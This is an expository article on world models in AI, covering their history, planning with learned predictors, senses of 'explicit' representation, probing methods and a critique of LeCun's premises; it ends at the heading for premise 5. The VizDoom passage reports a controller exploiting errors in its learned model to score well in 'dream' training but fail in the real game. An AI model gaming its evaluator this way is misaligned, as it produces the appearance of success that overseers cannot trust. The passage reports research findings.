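# World models as explicit representations for AI decisions: the proposals, the arguments and the evidence

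## What a world model is and how a machine decides with one

A world model is a part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that represents the state of its surroundings and predicts how that state changes, usually in response to the system's own actions. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a jug behind a cup. Before the arm moves, the robot's software computes the likely result of several movements. A straight reach would knock the cup over, a reach from the left would clear it, and a reach from above would also clear it but take longer. The software scores each predicted result and sends the movement with the best score to the motors.

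According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio all consider world models essential for AI that is smart, scientific and safe. LeCun left Meta to found a company on the idea. Researchers disagree about how much the term covers. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes two usages. In the older one, a world model is a distinct model of how the environment behaves that a system can run forward. The more recent usage is broader and includes any internal representation that captures predictive regularities. Planning needs a model in the older sense, because a planner must compute the results of actions the machine may never take.

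### From small-scale models to learned ones

The idea is older than AI as a field. The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on it before acting. Similarly, an engineer can work out whether a bridge will bear a train without building bridges to test. Craik split this process into three steps: translating outside events into symbols, deriving further symbols from these, and translating the result back into outside events.

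Craik thought machines could do the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of several frequencies into one that closely follows the tide at a given place. For Craik, a model must have the same structure of relations as the thing it imitates, in the aspects under consideration, but need not look like it. He also warned that every such model breaks down somewhere because it is a different thing from its original.

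The first AI researchers to take up the idea wrote their models by hand. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU used a simple "block world" to answer questions about objects on a table, such as whether a pyramid can support a block. According to Quanta Magazine, more realistic settings were too complex for models of this kind.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) concluded that robots could do without world models because "the world is its own best model", always up to date and complete in every detail, provided the robot senses it appropriately and often enough. The lowest layer of control in his robot Allen treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and moved the robot in the direction of the summed forces. Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached and then scurry away, although that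 layer made no predictions. Brooks's objection is strong for tasks where current sensor readings are enough to pick a good move. It is weaker where a mistake is serious and shows only later, since no sensor can register the result of a move the robot has not made.

Also in 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a neural network learn the model. His design paired two recurrent networks, which carry information over from earlier inputs. The model, M, learned to predict, and the controller, C, learned to act with M's help. Schmidhuber's later overview, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), points out that M could also be used to plan sequences of future actions. Computers of the time could do little with camera images. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) returned to the design with modern networks, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats their paper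 as the revival of a line of work that began in 1990.

"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a system with three parts that plays a car-racing game. A vision network compressed each frame of the game into 32 numbers. A memory network predicted the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action taken and its internal state, which carried information about earlier frames and actions. A very small controller, with 867 adjustable parameters, used the compressed frame and that internal state to set the steering, acceleration and braking. The system scored 906 on average, where 900 counts as solving the game. A controller that received only the compressed frame averaged 632 and wobbled in the corners.

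In a second experiment, on the shooting game VizDoom, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the memory network's predictions, which they call a dream. The controller then survived for an average of 1,092 time steps in the real game, where 750 counts as a solution. But a high score inside a learned model is weak evidence of success outside it, because the model makes mistakes that the controller can learn to exploit. In early trials, the controller found ways of moving that kept the predicted monsters from ever firing, which did not work in the real game. When the researchers removed nearly all randomness from the predictions, the predicted monsters did not fire whatever the controller did. The controller trained this way survived 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the game, fewer than a player that moved at random (210). The controller that scored 1,092 in the game had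 trained on predictions with extra randomness, where it scored only 918.

### Encoder, predictor, cost and planner

Control engineers have used predictive models to choose actions since the 1960s and 1970s, mostly with equations or simulators that they built by hand. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for comparing learned models, set out the usual modern form. It starts with an encoder E, a network that turns an observation o, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers s:

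s = E(o)

This list is the representation, or latent state. A predictor P takes the state and an action a and computes the next state:

s' = P(s, a)

Together these two networks make up the world model. They do roughly what Craik's first two steps do, translation and inference. Choosing an action takes two more parts. A cost function c assigns a number to a state and an action, low when the action brings the machine closer to its goal. A planner then looks for the sequence of actions with the smallest total

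J = c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + …

with one term for each step up to a fixed horizon. Only s₀ comes from a real observation. The predictor supplies the rest, s₁ = P(s₀, a₀), s₂ = P(s₁, a₁) and so on, each output serving as the next input. An error in an early prediction can thus carry over into all the later ones.

The goal appears only in the cost function. Oh considers this separation between learning how the world works and deciding what to do a key step toward more general intelligence, because a system can take on a new task by changing the cost function and keeping its model.

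A policy, by contrast, is a function that maps an observation directly to an action, a = π(o), without predicting the results. Allen's obstacle avoidance was a hand-written policy, but most policies in current research are neural networks that learn from rewards or from an expert's example. A system can contain a world model and still act by a policy. The controller in the racing game, for example, received features that carried information about the likely future, but it computed each action in a single step without comparing alternatives.

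The basic task of a large language model is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, then one token is chosen and added to the text, and the computation repeats. The model predicts how the text continues, whereas P predicts the state that follows an action. Text can describe actions and their consequences, and a language model may form something like a world model internally in order to predict it. But the basic design has no separate predictor that a planner could use to test candidate actions one by one.

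### Planning one step at a time

Model predictive control is the standard way to act on such predictions. The machine plans over a short horizon, carries out the first action or first few actions, observes the resulting state, and plans again.

A robot stands at position 0 on a line, and its goal is at position 2. It can move by −1, 0 or +1, and its predictor adds the move to the position, so P(s, a) = s + a. The cost of a step is the distance left to the goal after that step, c(s, a) = |s + a − 2|. With a horizon of two steps, there are nine sequences of moves, few enough to try them all. The last two columns of the table show the second round of planning.

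| Actions | Predicted positions from 0 | Total cost | Predicted positions from 0.5 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | −1, −2 | 7 | −0.5, −1.5 | 6 |
| −1, 0 | −1, −1 | 6 | −0.5, −0.5 | 5 |
| −1, +1 | −1, 0 | 5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 4 |
| 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 4 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3 |
| 0, +1 | 0, 1 | 3 | 0.5, 1.5 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | 1, 0 | 3 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| +1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1 |
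| +1, +1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1.5, 2.5 | 1 |

The planner picks (+1, +1), and the robot carries out the first +1. The floor is slippery and halves the move, so the robot ends up at 0.5 instead of 1. It observes its new position and plans again from there. Two sequences now tie at a cost of 1, and since both begin with +1, the robot carries out another +1.

If the floor halves this move too, the robot is now at 1. It would have stopped here, halfway to the goal, if it had carried out its original plan without looking. Instead it plans a third time, finds that (+1, 0) has a predicted cost of 0, and moves on to 1.5. Model predictive control keeps part of Brooks's advice, in that the machine takes a fresh reading of the world after every move.

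Replanning updates the position the robot plans from but doesn't change the predictor. At 1.5, the predictor still adds a full unit for every +1, so it predicts that moving would take the robot to 2.5. Since 1.5 and 2.5 are equally far from 2, staying put looks as good as moving, even though another +1 on the slippery floor would take the robot to 2. A robot that breaks the tie by staying put never reaches 2, however often it replans, unless it gets a better predictor.

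### When there are too many sequences to try

Trying every sequence soon becomes impossible. With three possible actions at each step, there are 59,049 sequences of ten steps and about 3.5 billion of twenty. A motor that accepts any value within a range gives infinitely many. Many planners therefore use the cross-entropy method, which samples sequences and gradually concentrates on the promising ones.

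In the version that Maes and colleagues describe for continuous actions, the planner keeps a mean and a spread for every action in the sequence. It draws a batch of random candidate sequences around the means, runs each through the predictor and adds up its costs. It then keeps the few candidates with the lowest total cost, called the elites, and recomputes the means and spreads from them, so the next batch tends to fall closer to the elites. After a fixed number of rounds, the planner returns the means as its plan.

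For discrete actions, the planner keeps a probability for each action at each step. On the line, −1, 0 and +1 each start at one third. Suppose the first batch contains (+1, +1), (+1, 0), (0, 0) and (−1, +1), with costs of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the planner keeps the best two. Both start with +1, so the probability of +1 at the first step rises to 1. At the second step, +1 and 0 get one half each. The next batch can contain only these two sequences, and the planner chooses (+1, +1) because it has the lower cost.

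In the same example, the action −1 now has probability zero at both steps, so the method can never sample it again. This would be a mistake in a problem where the best plan begins with a step away from the goal. An optional smoothing term avoids this by leaving every action a small probability. The method still may not find the best sequence, and it needs larger batches as the number of possible actions grows. If the predictor is differentiable, a planner can instead compute how to adjust each action to lower the cost, although this can become unstable over long horizons.

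Planning this way takes longer than using a policy. With 100 candidates, 10 rounds and a horizon of 10 steps, the planner runs the predictor 10,000 times for one plan, while a policy needs only one pass through its network. But the planner also leaves a record of the predicted outcome and score of every option it rejected, which a policy does not.

Whether planning also leads to better actions depends on the task. Maes and colleagues compared several systems on two simulated manipulation tasks, under conditions close to their training data. On Push-T, which requires pushing a T-shaped block into place, a policy that imitated expert actions succeeded in 75% of trials, while planners with the world models LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and PLDM reached 94%, 92% and 78%. On a task with cubes, the policy reached 84%, and only DINO-WM did better, at 86%. A fourth planning system, TD-MPC2, reached only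 12% on Push-T and 4% on the cube task when it learned from recorded data alone. The researchers conjecture that it chose actions unlike any in the data, for which its predictions were misleading. If so, it failed much as the VizDoom controller had, because a search for actions with the best predicted results also finds actions whose results the predictor gets wrong.

### The main families

World models differ mainly in what they use as a state and what they predict. Joint-embedding models, which LeCun champions, predict a representation of missing or future data rather than its pixels. Generative world models produce the predicted observation itself, usually as video frames that respond to a player's or driver's actions. Three-dimensional scene models, such as World Labs' Marble, build a space that a viewer can move through. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026) describes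 the current ones as static, meaning that they supply a state but do not predict how it changes. Symbolic world models, which descend from SHRDLU's model of blocks, store named objects and relations and predict with rules or programs that a person can read.

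## What makes a representation explicit, and what counts as a concept

Writers often call world models explicit, but they do not all mean the same thing. Bariach, in *When AI & Human Worlds Collide*, contrasts the implicit representations that language models seem to develop during training with the explicit approach of world models. In this usage, a learned model whose latent state nobody can read still counts as explicit, because it is built to represent the environment. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, goes further and wants engineers to build world models with symbolic AI or conventional software instead of neural networks, so that they can prove general statements about how the models behave.

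"Explicit" can refer to at least four properties. The sorting below is new here and not standard terminology:

- *Separate*: the model occupies a distinct part of the system, and a planner or a person can query that part without running the rest.
- *Decodable*: a simple readout recovers the value of a known variable, such as a car's speed, from the representation.
- *Named*: the variables have labels that people understand, and the decision passes through those variables.
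- *Specified*: a formal language, such as logic or program code, defines the variables and the rules by which they change.

Separateness is a property of a whole model, while the other properties apply to particular variables. For example, it can be possible to decode speed from a representation but not colour.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have drawn related distinctions since at least the 1980s. Daniel Dennett described three styles of representation, which Spitzer (2016) illustrates in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. Explicit representations are physical items that a system stores and can interpret, such as the sentences "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears". Implicit representations follow logically from explicit ones, as "Eeyore has ears" follows from these two. Tacit representations are built into the way the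 system works. A pocket calculator returns 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up any rule of arithmetic, because its circuits make it behave as the rules require.

Spitzer notes that if the calculator looked up its answers in a table, the table's entries would be explicit representations. But Worden uses such a table as an example of a device that nobody should trust, because a multiplier that consists of a huge unstructured list of products may pass 120 tests and still fail on the next pair of numbers. Engineers can prove that an ordinary calculator works for every pair because its design is simple enough. Being able to look up individual facts doesn't provide this assurance, which is why "specified" includes the rules as well as the variables.

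Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses a chess program that a rival designer described by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The program represented the position on the board but not the advice about the queen. Cummins describes several ways this could happen. The program might simply execute an instruction to move the queen early. It could not then reason from the instruction or check it against evidence, although it can do both with its record of the board. Or the habit might depend on the opponents. If the program's tactics for controlling the centre are weak, good players will exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights.

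*Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) discusses two opposed views of when information is explicit, which David Kirsh labelled structural and process. On the structural view, explicitness depends on the form in which a system stores the information, and on the process view, it depends on how much computation the system needs to extract it. A register of births contains the name of a town's oldest resident, for instance, but a clerk has to search for it. The paper defends an intermediate position that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. In *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992), Andy Clark argued that code and process cannot be separated. If so, a representation is explicit only relative to whatever reads it. A researcher's readout may then recover a variable that the system's own planner cannot use.

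### Which senses imply which

Only one of the twelve possible implications among the four senses holds. If a variable is named, it is also decodable, because anyone can read its value directly. Even this holds only if the label is accurate. A variable called "pedestrian" that actually tracks zebra crossings is a poor guide to where the pedestrians are.

A model can be separate without having any of the other properties. For example, a separate learned predictor may hold an object's position in such a tangled form that no simple readout can recover it, and its numbers may have neither labels nor formal definitions.

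A policy network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may contain the car's speed in decodable form, but it has no separate model that a planner could query about the road ahead. Being able to decode the speed also does not give the network a variable called "speed" or a formal definition of one.

A variable can have a name without being formally specified. For example, a car may brake whenever a learned detector outputs "pedestrian", although nobody has formally defined a pedestrian. A variable can also have a name without belonging to a separate model. In an old control program, hundreds of scattered lines of code may read and change a variable called "speed", and no one can take out the part that predicts speed and run it alone.

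A representation can be specified without having the other properties. The queen instruction in Cummins's example has an exact form in program code, but the running program has no separate part that it could query about the instruction. A program found by automatic search may define its variables precisely but call them x1 to x40, so they are specified but not named. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from a given position, but no simple readout recovers the answer from the placement of the pieces.

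### Four accounts of a concept

Here, a concept is a variable or category that people use to describe a situation, such as speed, person or blocked road. It is less clear what corresponds to a concept inside a machine. *what the hell is a representation anyway* recommends distinguishing a representation's content, which is what it is about, from its vehicle, which is the physical or numerical item that carries it.

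On one account, the vehicle is a direction in the representation, meaning a fixed combination of its numbers. For example, moving the representation along one direction makes the situation it describes more or less red. According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent variables in this way. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. Smith considers the evidence good for the weak version, that networks represent some variables as directions. The strong version is that directions account for everything the network represents, which no number of examples can establish.

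Directions also match human concepts only loosely. Smith points out that a direction could hold something like the counter in a program's loop, which has a clear function but no meaning in terms of the input. How many concepts a network has is also unclear. Three colours and three shapes need only six directions, but a search method with room for more may list nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident that the strong hypothesis was wrong.

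A factor of variation, by contrast, is a property of the world. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) suppose that the world has variables z, such as position, velocity, colour and lighting, and that an unknown process g turns them into the observed data, x = g(z). A good encoder undoes g. This account gives researchers a definite target to compare a representation with, but many human concepts are not factors of variation. Whether a road is blocked, for example, depends on the positions of several objects and the width of the approaching vehicle.

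An object slot is a section of the representation reserved for one object and its properties. A robot could have one slot for the jug and another for the cup, and update each slot as its object moves. Gary Marcus, whom Worden quotes, similarly defines a world model as persistent, stable and updatable representations of a set of entities. Slots are less suited to things without clear boundaries, such as fog or a slippery floor.

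In the oldest account in AI, a concept is a symbol with rules. In Spitzer's summary, a symbol stands for something, has an arbitrary relation to it, and can combine with other symbols. A machine can derive "Socrates is short" from "Socrates is short and Socrates is ugly" by a rule that depends only on the form of the sentence. SHRDLU used symbols of this kind to reason about its blocks. Symbols make specification possible, but a robot with a camera also needs something that turns pixels into the right symbols, and formal rules for the symbols don't ensure that this step is done correctly.

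### Information that is present and information that is used

The usual test of whether a variable is decodable is a linear probe. Researchers run the trained network, without changing it, on examples for which they know the variable's true value. They then fit a weighted sum of the representation's numbers r₁, r₂ and so on to this value:

ŷ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + b

Finally, they measure how well the estimate ŷ matches the true value on new examples. The readout has to be simple. A large network can learn to find pedestrians even in raw pixels, so its success on a representation would show little about what the representation itself makes easy to read.

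Take a car whose encoder turns its speed v, in metres per second, and its distance d from an obstacle, in metres, into two numbers:

r₁ = 0.6v + 0.8d

r₂ = −0.8v + 0.6d

An encoder that rotates two variables, speed and distance, might represent a speed of 5 and a distance of 10 as (11, 2). Neither number is the speed or the distance, but a probe with weights 0.6 and −0.8 recovers the speed exactly: 0.6 × 11 − 0.8 × 2 = 5. Klindt and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, one training method recovers the world's variables up to a rotation or reflection. Even then, the variables can be decoded from the representation but are not labelled in it.

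Suppose the car brakes whenever 0.8r₁ + 0.6r₂ falls below 8. This sum equals d, so the car brakes based on distance alone. The speed probe is still perfectly accurate, even though speed has no effect on the decision. A successful probe therefore proves only that the information is present, and the system may not use it.

Researchers test whether a decision uses a representation by changing the representation and seeing whether the decision changes. Adding 3 to r₁ and subtracting 4 from r₂ gives (14, −2). This raises the probe's speed reading from 5 to 10 and leaves the distance at 10, and the car does not brake. No change to the speed alone would make it brake. Subtracting 4 from r₁ and 3 from r₂ instead gives (7, −1), which leaves the speed at 5 but reduces the distance to 5, and the car brakes.

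Researchers have made such edits in real networks, including Othello-GPT, a language model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Smith gives the directions that control whether a language model refuses a request as robust examples. But a reader who had tested such edits at scale replied that for many concepts the edits did not steer the model well.

A negative result is hard to interpret with either method. If a linear probe fails, the network may still encode the variable nonlinearly. If an intervention has no effect, the network may hold a second copy of the variable that the edit did not change. A positive result from an intervention can also mislead, because the edit may create a combination of activations that no real observation produces. The network's response then reveals little about how it normally makes decisions.

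### Five hard cases

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and switches off the heating at a set point. The bend is easy to read, is labelled by a scale in degrees, and controls the heating. The temperature is therefore decodable and named, although the device models almost nothing and predicts nothing. Ramsey (2009), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, argues that cognitive scientists should stop counting mere receptors as representations. Whether or not they should, the four senses do not measure how much of the world a model covers.

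A chess engine's board array, which records the piece on each square, is explicit in all four senses, but the engine's reasons for a move may not be. Smith gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If AlphaZero prefers a move because a search 200 moves deep gave better results on average, there may be no single place in the program that represents that reason. Engineers could record the whole search, but they would still have to work out which of its many branches mattered.

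A route planner's road graph stores junctions, the roads between them and each road's travel time. It too meets all four conditions, although it can still be wrong, for instance about a bridge that closed yesterday. Cummins describes the opposite case, directions that lead to his house by turns and landmarks without stating where the house is. Someone with two such sets of directions would have to follow them, on the ground or on a detailed map, to tell whether they lead to the same place. The directions resemble a policy, whereas a planner can use the graph to answer questions about routes that nobody has driven.

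A video encoder might turn each clip into 1,024 numbers with no labels or formal definitions. If a predictor uses these numbers to forecast what happens next, the two networks together form a separate model. Researchers have to test separately whether each variable can be decoded from the numbers, because decoding speed well does not show that they can also decode whether a child is about to step off the kerb.

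The last case is a driving network that correctly shows "pedestrian" on a screen but brakes only when the car ahead does. The label is accurate and easy to read, but the variable is not named in the sense defined above, because the decision to brake doesn't depend on it. With no car ahead, the screen would show "pedestrian" and the car would drive on. Testers could find the fault beforehand by switching the internal "pedestrian" value on and off and seeing that the braking doesn't change. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes another network that relied on the wrong cue. It classified skin lesions well on the kinds of photos it was trained on, but had learned a shortcut. Concept bottlenecks are one attempt to force decisions to pass through labelled variables.

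| Case | Separate | Decodable | Named | Specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: temperature | Current value only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess engine: board array | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Route planner: road graph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video representation of 1,024 numbers | With its own predictor | Depends on the variable | No | No |
| "Pedestrian" label outside the decision | No | Yes | No | No |

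## LeCun's argument for learned world models, premise by premise

Yann LeCun wants AI systems to have a separate world model whose variables are learned, mostly from video, rather than named or defined by people. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper he wrote while chief AI scientist at Meta, describes a complete architecture with such a model and argues that larger language models will not be enough for human-level AI. He has since extended the argument, most fully in a 2026 keynote at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV). *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), is an edited version of that talk.

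### The six modules

The 2022 architecture has six modules:

- *Perception* turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- The *world model* fills in what the sensors missed and predicts which states could follow, including the results of actions the machine is only considering.
- The *cost* module computes a single number, the energy, for a present or predicted state. LeCun describes it as the machine's level of discomfort.
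- The *actor* proposes sequences of actions, looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost, and sends its first action or first few actions to the motors.
- *Short-term memory* stores past, present and predicted states together with their costs.
- The *configurator* prepares the other modules for the task at hand and divides a long task into subgoals.

Perception, world model, cost and actor do the work of the encoder, predictor, cost function and planner in model predictive control. The cost module, though, has two parts, and the energy of a state s is their sum:

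C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers fix in advance and learning cannot change. It could be high when the machine is close to a fire, for example, or when its battery is empty. TC is the critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic costs. It trains on earlier states from memory, each paired with the intrinsic cost that followed. A robot with a third of its charge left has no battery cost yet, but its critic may have learned that being far from the charger with that much charge usually leads to a high cost later. The planner can then avoid costs that would arise beyond its planning horizon. Engineers could also build safety guardrails into the intrinsic cost, which is why LeCun warns against letting the configurator alter it in complex ways.

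All the modules are differentiable, so the actor can compute how a small change to each action would change the cost. LeCun also wants the world model to predict at several levels of detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. One can predict several minutes ahead that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them and ladle batter into a pan, but one can predict the exact path of the cook's hands only over a very short time. A machine would therefore plan the high-level steps first. Each step would set a condition for the level below, such as having the ingredients properly mixed, and a second round of planning would find movements that meet it.

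LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a task into subgoals. Language models, however, can easily list the steps of a recipe.

LeCun does not claim to have been first with these ideas, and says other researchers had already proposed nearly all of them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that LeCun was still passing off old ideas as new. In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, Marcus writes that he had already made nearly every point in one of LeCun's interviews, mostly in a 2018 paper that LeCun had dismissed as "mostly wrong". This dispute is about credit. Whether the argument is right depends on five premises, which LeCun has stated in different places and which this section orders for convenience.

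### Premise 1: errors compound from token to token

In his talks, LeCun has argued that a language model is increasingly likely to go wrong the longer its answer gets. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, this gives 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

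The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. In 100 answers of 100 tokens each, a 1% error rate means 100 wrong tokens. If the errors are independent, about 37 of the answers contain none. But if all 100 errors are in one answer because the model misinterpreted the question, the other 99 answers are correct.

Recovery matters just as much. If a model that has gone off course has a probability r of getting back on course at each further token, its long-run chance of being on course is r/(r + e). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that chance levels off at about 0.91 as the answer gets longer.

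Tools can also help. A model that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again. If each attempt has a 37% chance of being right and a test reliably recognises a correct program, ten attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. This calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but ten attempts based on the same misunderstanding may all fail.

LeCun accepts part of this. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he grants that a system can run and check programs and mathematical proofs. He also grants that some systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, although he no longer counts these as "pure" language models. His remaining objection is that people ask an endless variety of questions. Developers can train a model on expert answers to the common ones, but a model that seemed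 brilliant may produce nonsense when asked an unusual one. This is a serious concern, but it is a different argument. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so it does not apply if they cluster in unfamiliar questions.

At ECCV, LeCun also acknowledged that AI can write code and win mathematical olympiads. Long proofs would almost never succeed if one token in a hundred were wrong and the systems could not recover, so either errors are much rarer than that or the systems recover from most of them.

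Errors also compound when a planner runs its predictor 100 times in a row. Model predictive control limits this error by using fresh observations, and a language model can correct itself in a similar way by running its code and reading the result. The premise therefore supports giving any system feedback, but it gives little reason to prefer one of the two designs.

### Premise 2: text carries too little information

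LeCun often compares a language model's training data with what a small child sees. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* contains an earlier version of this comparison, with numbers quite different from those in the ECCV talk.

| | Lex Fridman Podcast | ECCV talk |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | 10¹³ tokens of 2 bytes: 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 3 × 10¹³ tokens of 2 to 3 bytes: about 10¹⁴ bytes |
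| Data through the optic nerves | 20 million bytes a second | 2 million fibres at 1 byte a second |
| Waking hours in four years | 16,000 | 60,000 (as printed) |
| Child's visual data, as stated | About 10¹⁵ bytes | About 10¹⁴ bytes |

The 60,000 hours must be a mistake, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours, including sleep. They would also give 4.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about four times the stated total. With 16,000 hours, or 11 a day, the calculation works:

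2,000,000 × 1 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Perhaps "sixteen" became "sixty" somewhere between the talk and the translation.

The ratio of the child's data to the language model's changed more, from over 50 in the podcast version to about 1 in the ECCV version, because the ECCV estimate is ten times lower for the optic nerves and five times higher for text. LeCun still concludes that text alone contains far too little information. But if the amounts are equal, a shortage of bytes cannot explain why a four-year-old understands the physical world better than a language model does.

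Bytes are a poor measure of learning in any case. By LeCun's figures, a child who looks at a white wall for an hour receives 7.2 billion bytes, about as many as 7,000 books of a million characters each contain, and learns next to nothing from them. Children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data, yet they also learn that objects fall and continue to exist when out of reach. LeCun himself rightly wants an encoder to discard most of what a camera records, so the discarded data can hardly count in favour of video.

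The 2022 paper has a better version of the premise, which concerns what text contains. LeCun writes that much of common sense does not appear in any text, because people acquire it by dealing with the physical world. For example, few people have ever written down how far they can tilt a full jug before it spills. A language model's knowledge of such things may therefore be shallow, however much text it is trained on.

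This version is testable. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero, both advocates of the approach, put online on October 29, 2026. They claim that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If the claim holds up, it will support the view that the right data can make up for a lot of size, though a language model might also improve with the same data. Developers already add images and video to the training of large models, so premise 2 alone does not justify a new architecture. LeCun also needs to show that the usual way of adding them works badly, which is premise 4.

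### Premise 3: language models do not predict the results of actions or search over them

LeCun thinks the main benefit of a world model is that a machine can use it to plan, even in situations it has never met. In the conversation with Manyika, he says that a pure language model does not plan but produces one token after another, with no optimisation or search. In the ECCV talk, he describes chain of thought, in which a model writes many intermediate tokens before it answers, as a way to compensate for this.

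Manyika pointed out that developers already combine language models with search, for example by generating several solutions and scoring them against one another. LeCun agreed that this is search, but called it very primitive. He thinks the search should happen in an abstract, continuous representation instead of in language.

A continuous representation lets a planner use slopes. If a throw lands short, the planner can use the slope of the error to estimate how much harder to throw. The words "left" and "right" have no such slope between them, so a search over words has to try the alternatives.

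But many important decisions are choices between separate alternatives. In the 2022 paper, LeCun gives the example of a self-driving car that must turn left or right at a fork, and says that choices at high levels of abstraction are likely to be of this kind. The actor may then have to try every option or use a method such as Monte Carlo tree search, which explores mostly the promising branches of a tree of possible moves. Manyika mentioned that developers use the same method with language models. LeCun hopes that training can produce representations that turn such choices into continuous ones, but he has not shown that it can.

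Search can also take too long. LeCun's example is the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. In principle, it could solve any problem for which it could recognise a solution, but the number of possibilities usually grows too fast as problems get larger. There are 181,440 round trips through ten cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ through twenty. A successful search therefore needs one component to generate promising candidates and another to score them. In chess and Go programs, a neural network generates the candidate moves, and a language model can do the same for plans in words.

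LeCun wrote in 2022 that it was "essentially impossible" to give a language model a goal dynamically. People now do this whenever they ask an agent to fix a program or book a trip, although the goal is then part of the text and not an objective function that the system minimises. So the premise is true of a bare token predictor but out of date for systems that generate, test and revise. A token predictor may also represent the results of actions internally, as Othello-GPT seems to do with its board. Experiments will have to settle whether planning in a learned representation works better than searching with a language model, and the answer may well differ between pouring from a jug and planning a trip.

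### Premise 4: predicting every pixel is hopeless

A language model can handle uncertainty by giving every possible next token a probability, because its vocabulary is finite. A model can't do the same for every possible image, because even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰, and a video frame has far more.

If a network instead has to make a single prediction, that prediction tends to be blurry. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of the two possible images, which shows a half-transparent ball on each side. LeCun notes that early video predictors produced blurry predictions.

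A larger network would not solve this, because the input lacks the necessary information. In the ECCV talk, LeCun describes a camera filming the corner of a room. What it records next depends partly on whether someone walks in, which can't be determined from the current frame. He proposes predicting a representation that leaves out the unpredictable details, as joint-embedding architectures do. He takes physics as an example, where the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, amount and temperature without using the positions of individual molecules.

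A video generator can produce a plausible frame without computing a probability for every possible one, which weakens the premise. A diffusion model, for example, learns to remove noise from an image in small steps, and it can produce different futures by starting from different noise. A planner could sample several of these futures and choose an action that works in most of them. LeCun's 2022 paper itself lists generative video models that researchers had applied to robot control. He can still argue that such models waste computation on details like the leaves of roadside trees, but inefficiency is a much weaker objection than calling the approach "hopeless".

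The remedy has a weakness too, because unpredictable things can be important. A driver cannot predict whether a child will run out from behind a parked van, but has to allow for it. LeCun's design partly addresses this. Besides an encoder that can drop details, it has an extra input to the predictor, the latent variable, which represents whatever the present does not determine. By varying this input, the system can predict one future in which another car stops at the junction and one in which it doesn't, and slow down in case it doesn't. But this works only if the encoder has kept the relevant information. If the encoder has learned to ignore small figures at the roadside because they move unpredictably, the system will not predict a future with a child in the road.

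LeCun wants the representation to keep as much information as it can while remaining predictable. He also wants the configurator to direct perception to whatever the task requires, so his proposal relies heavily on the module he understands least.

### Premise 5: intelligence is quick learning of new tasks

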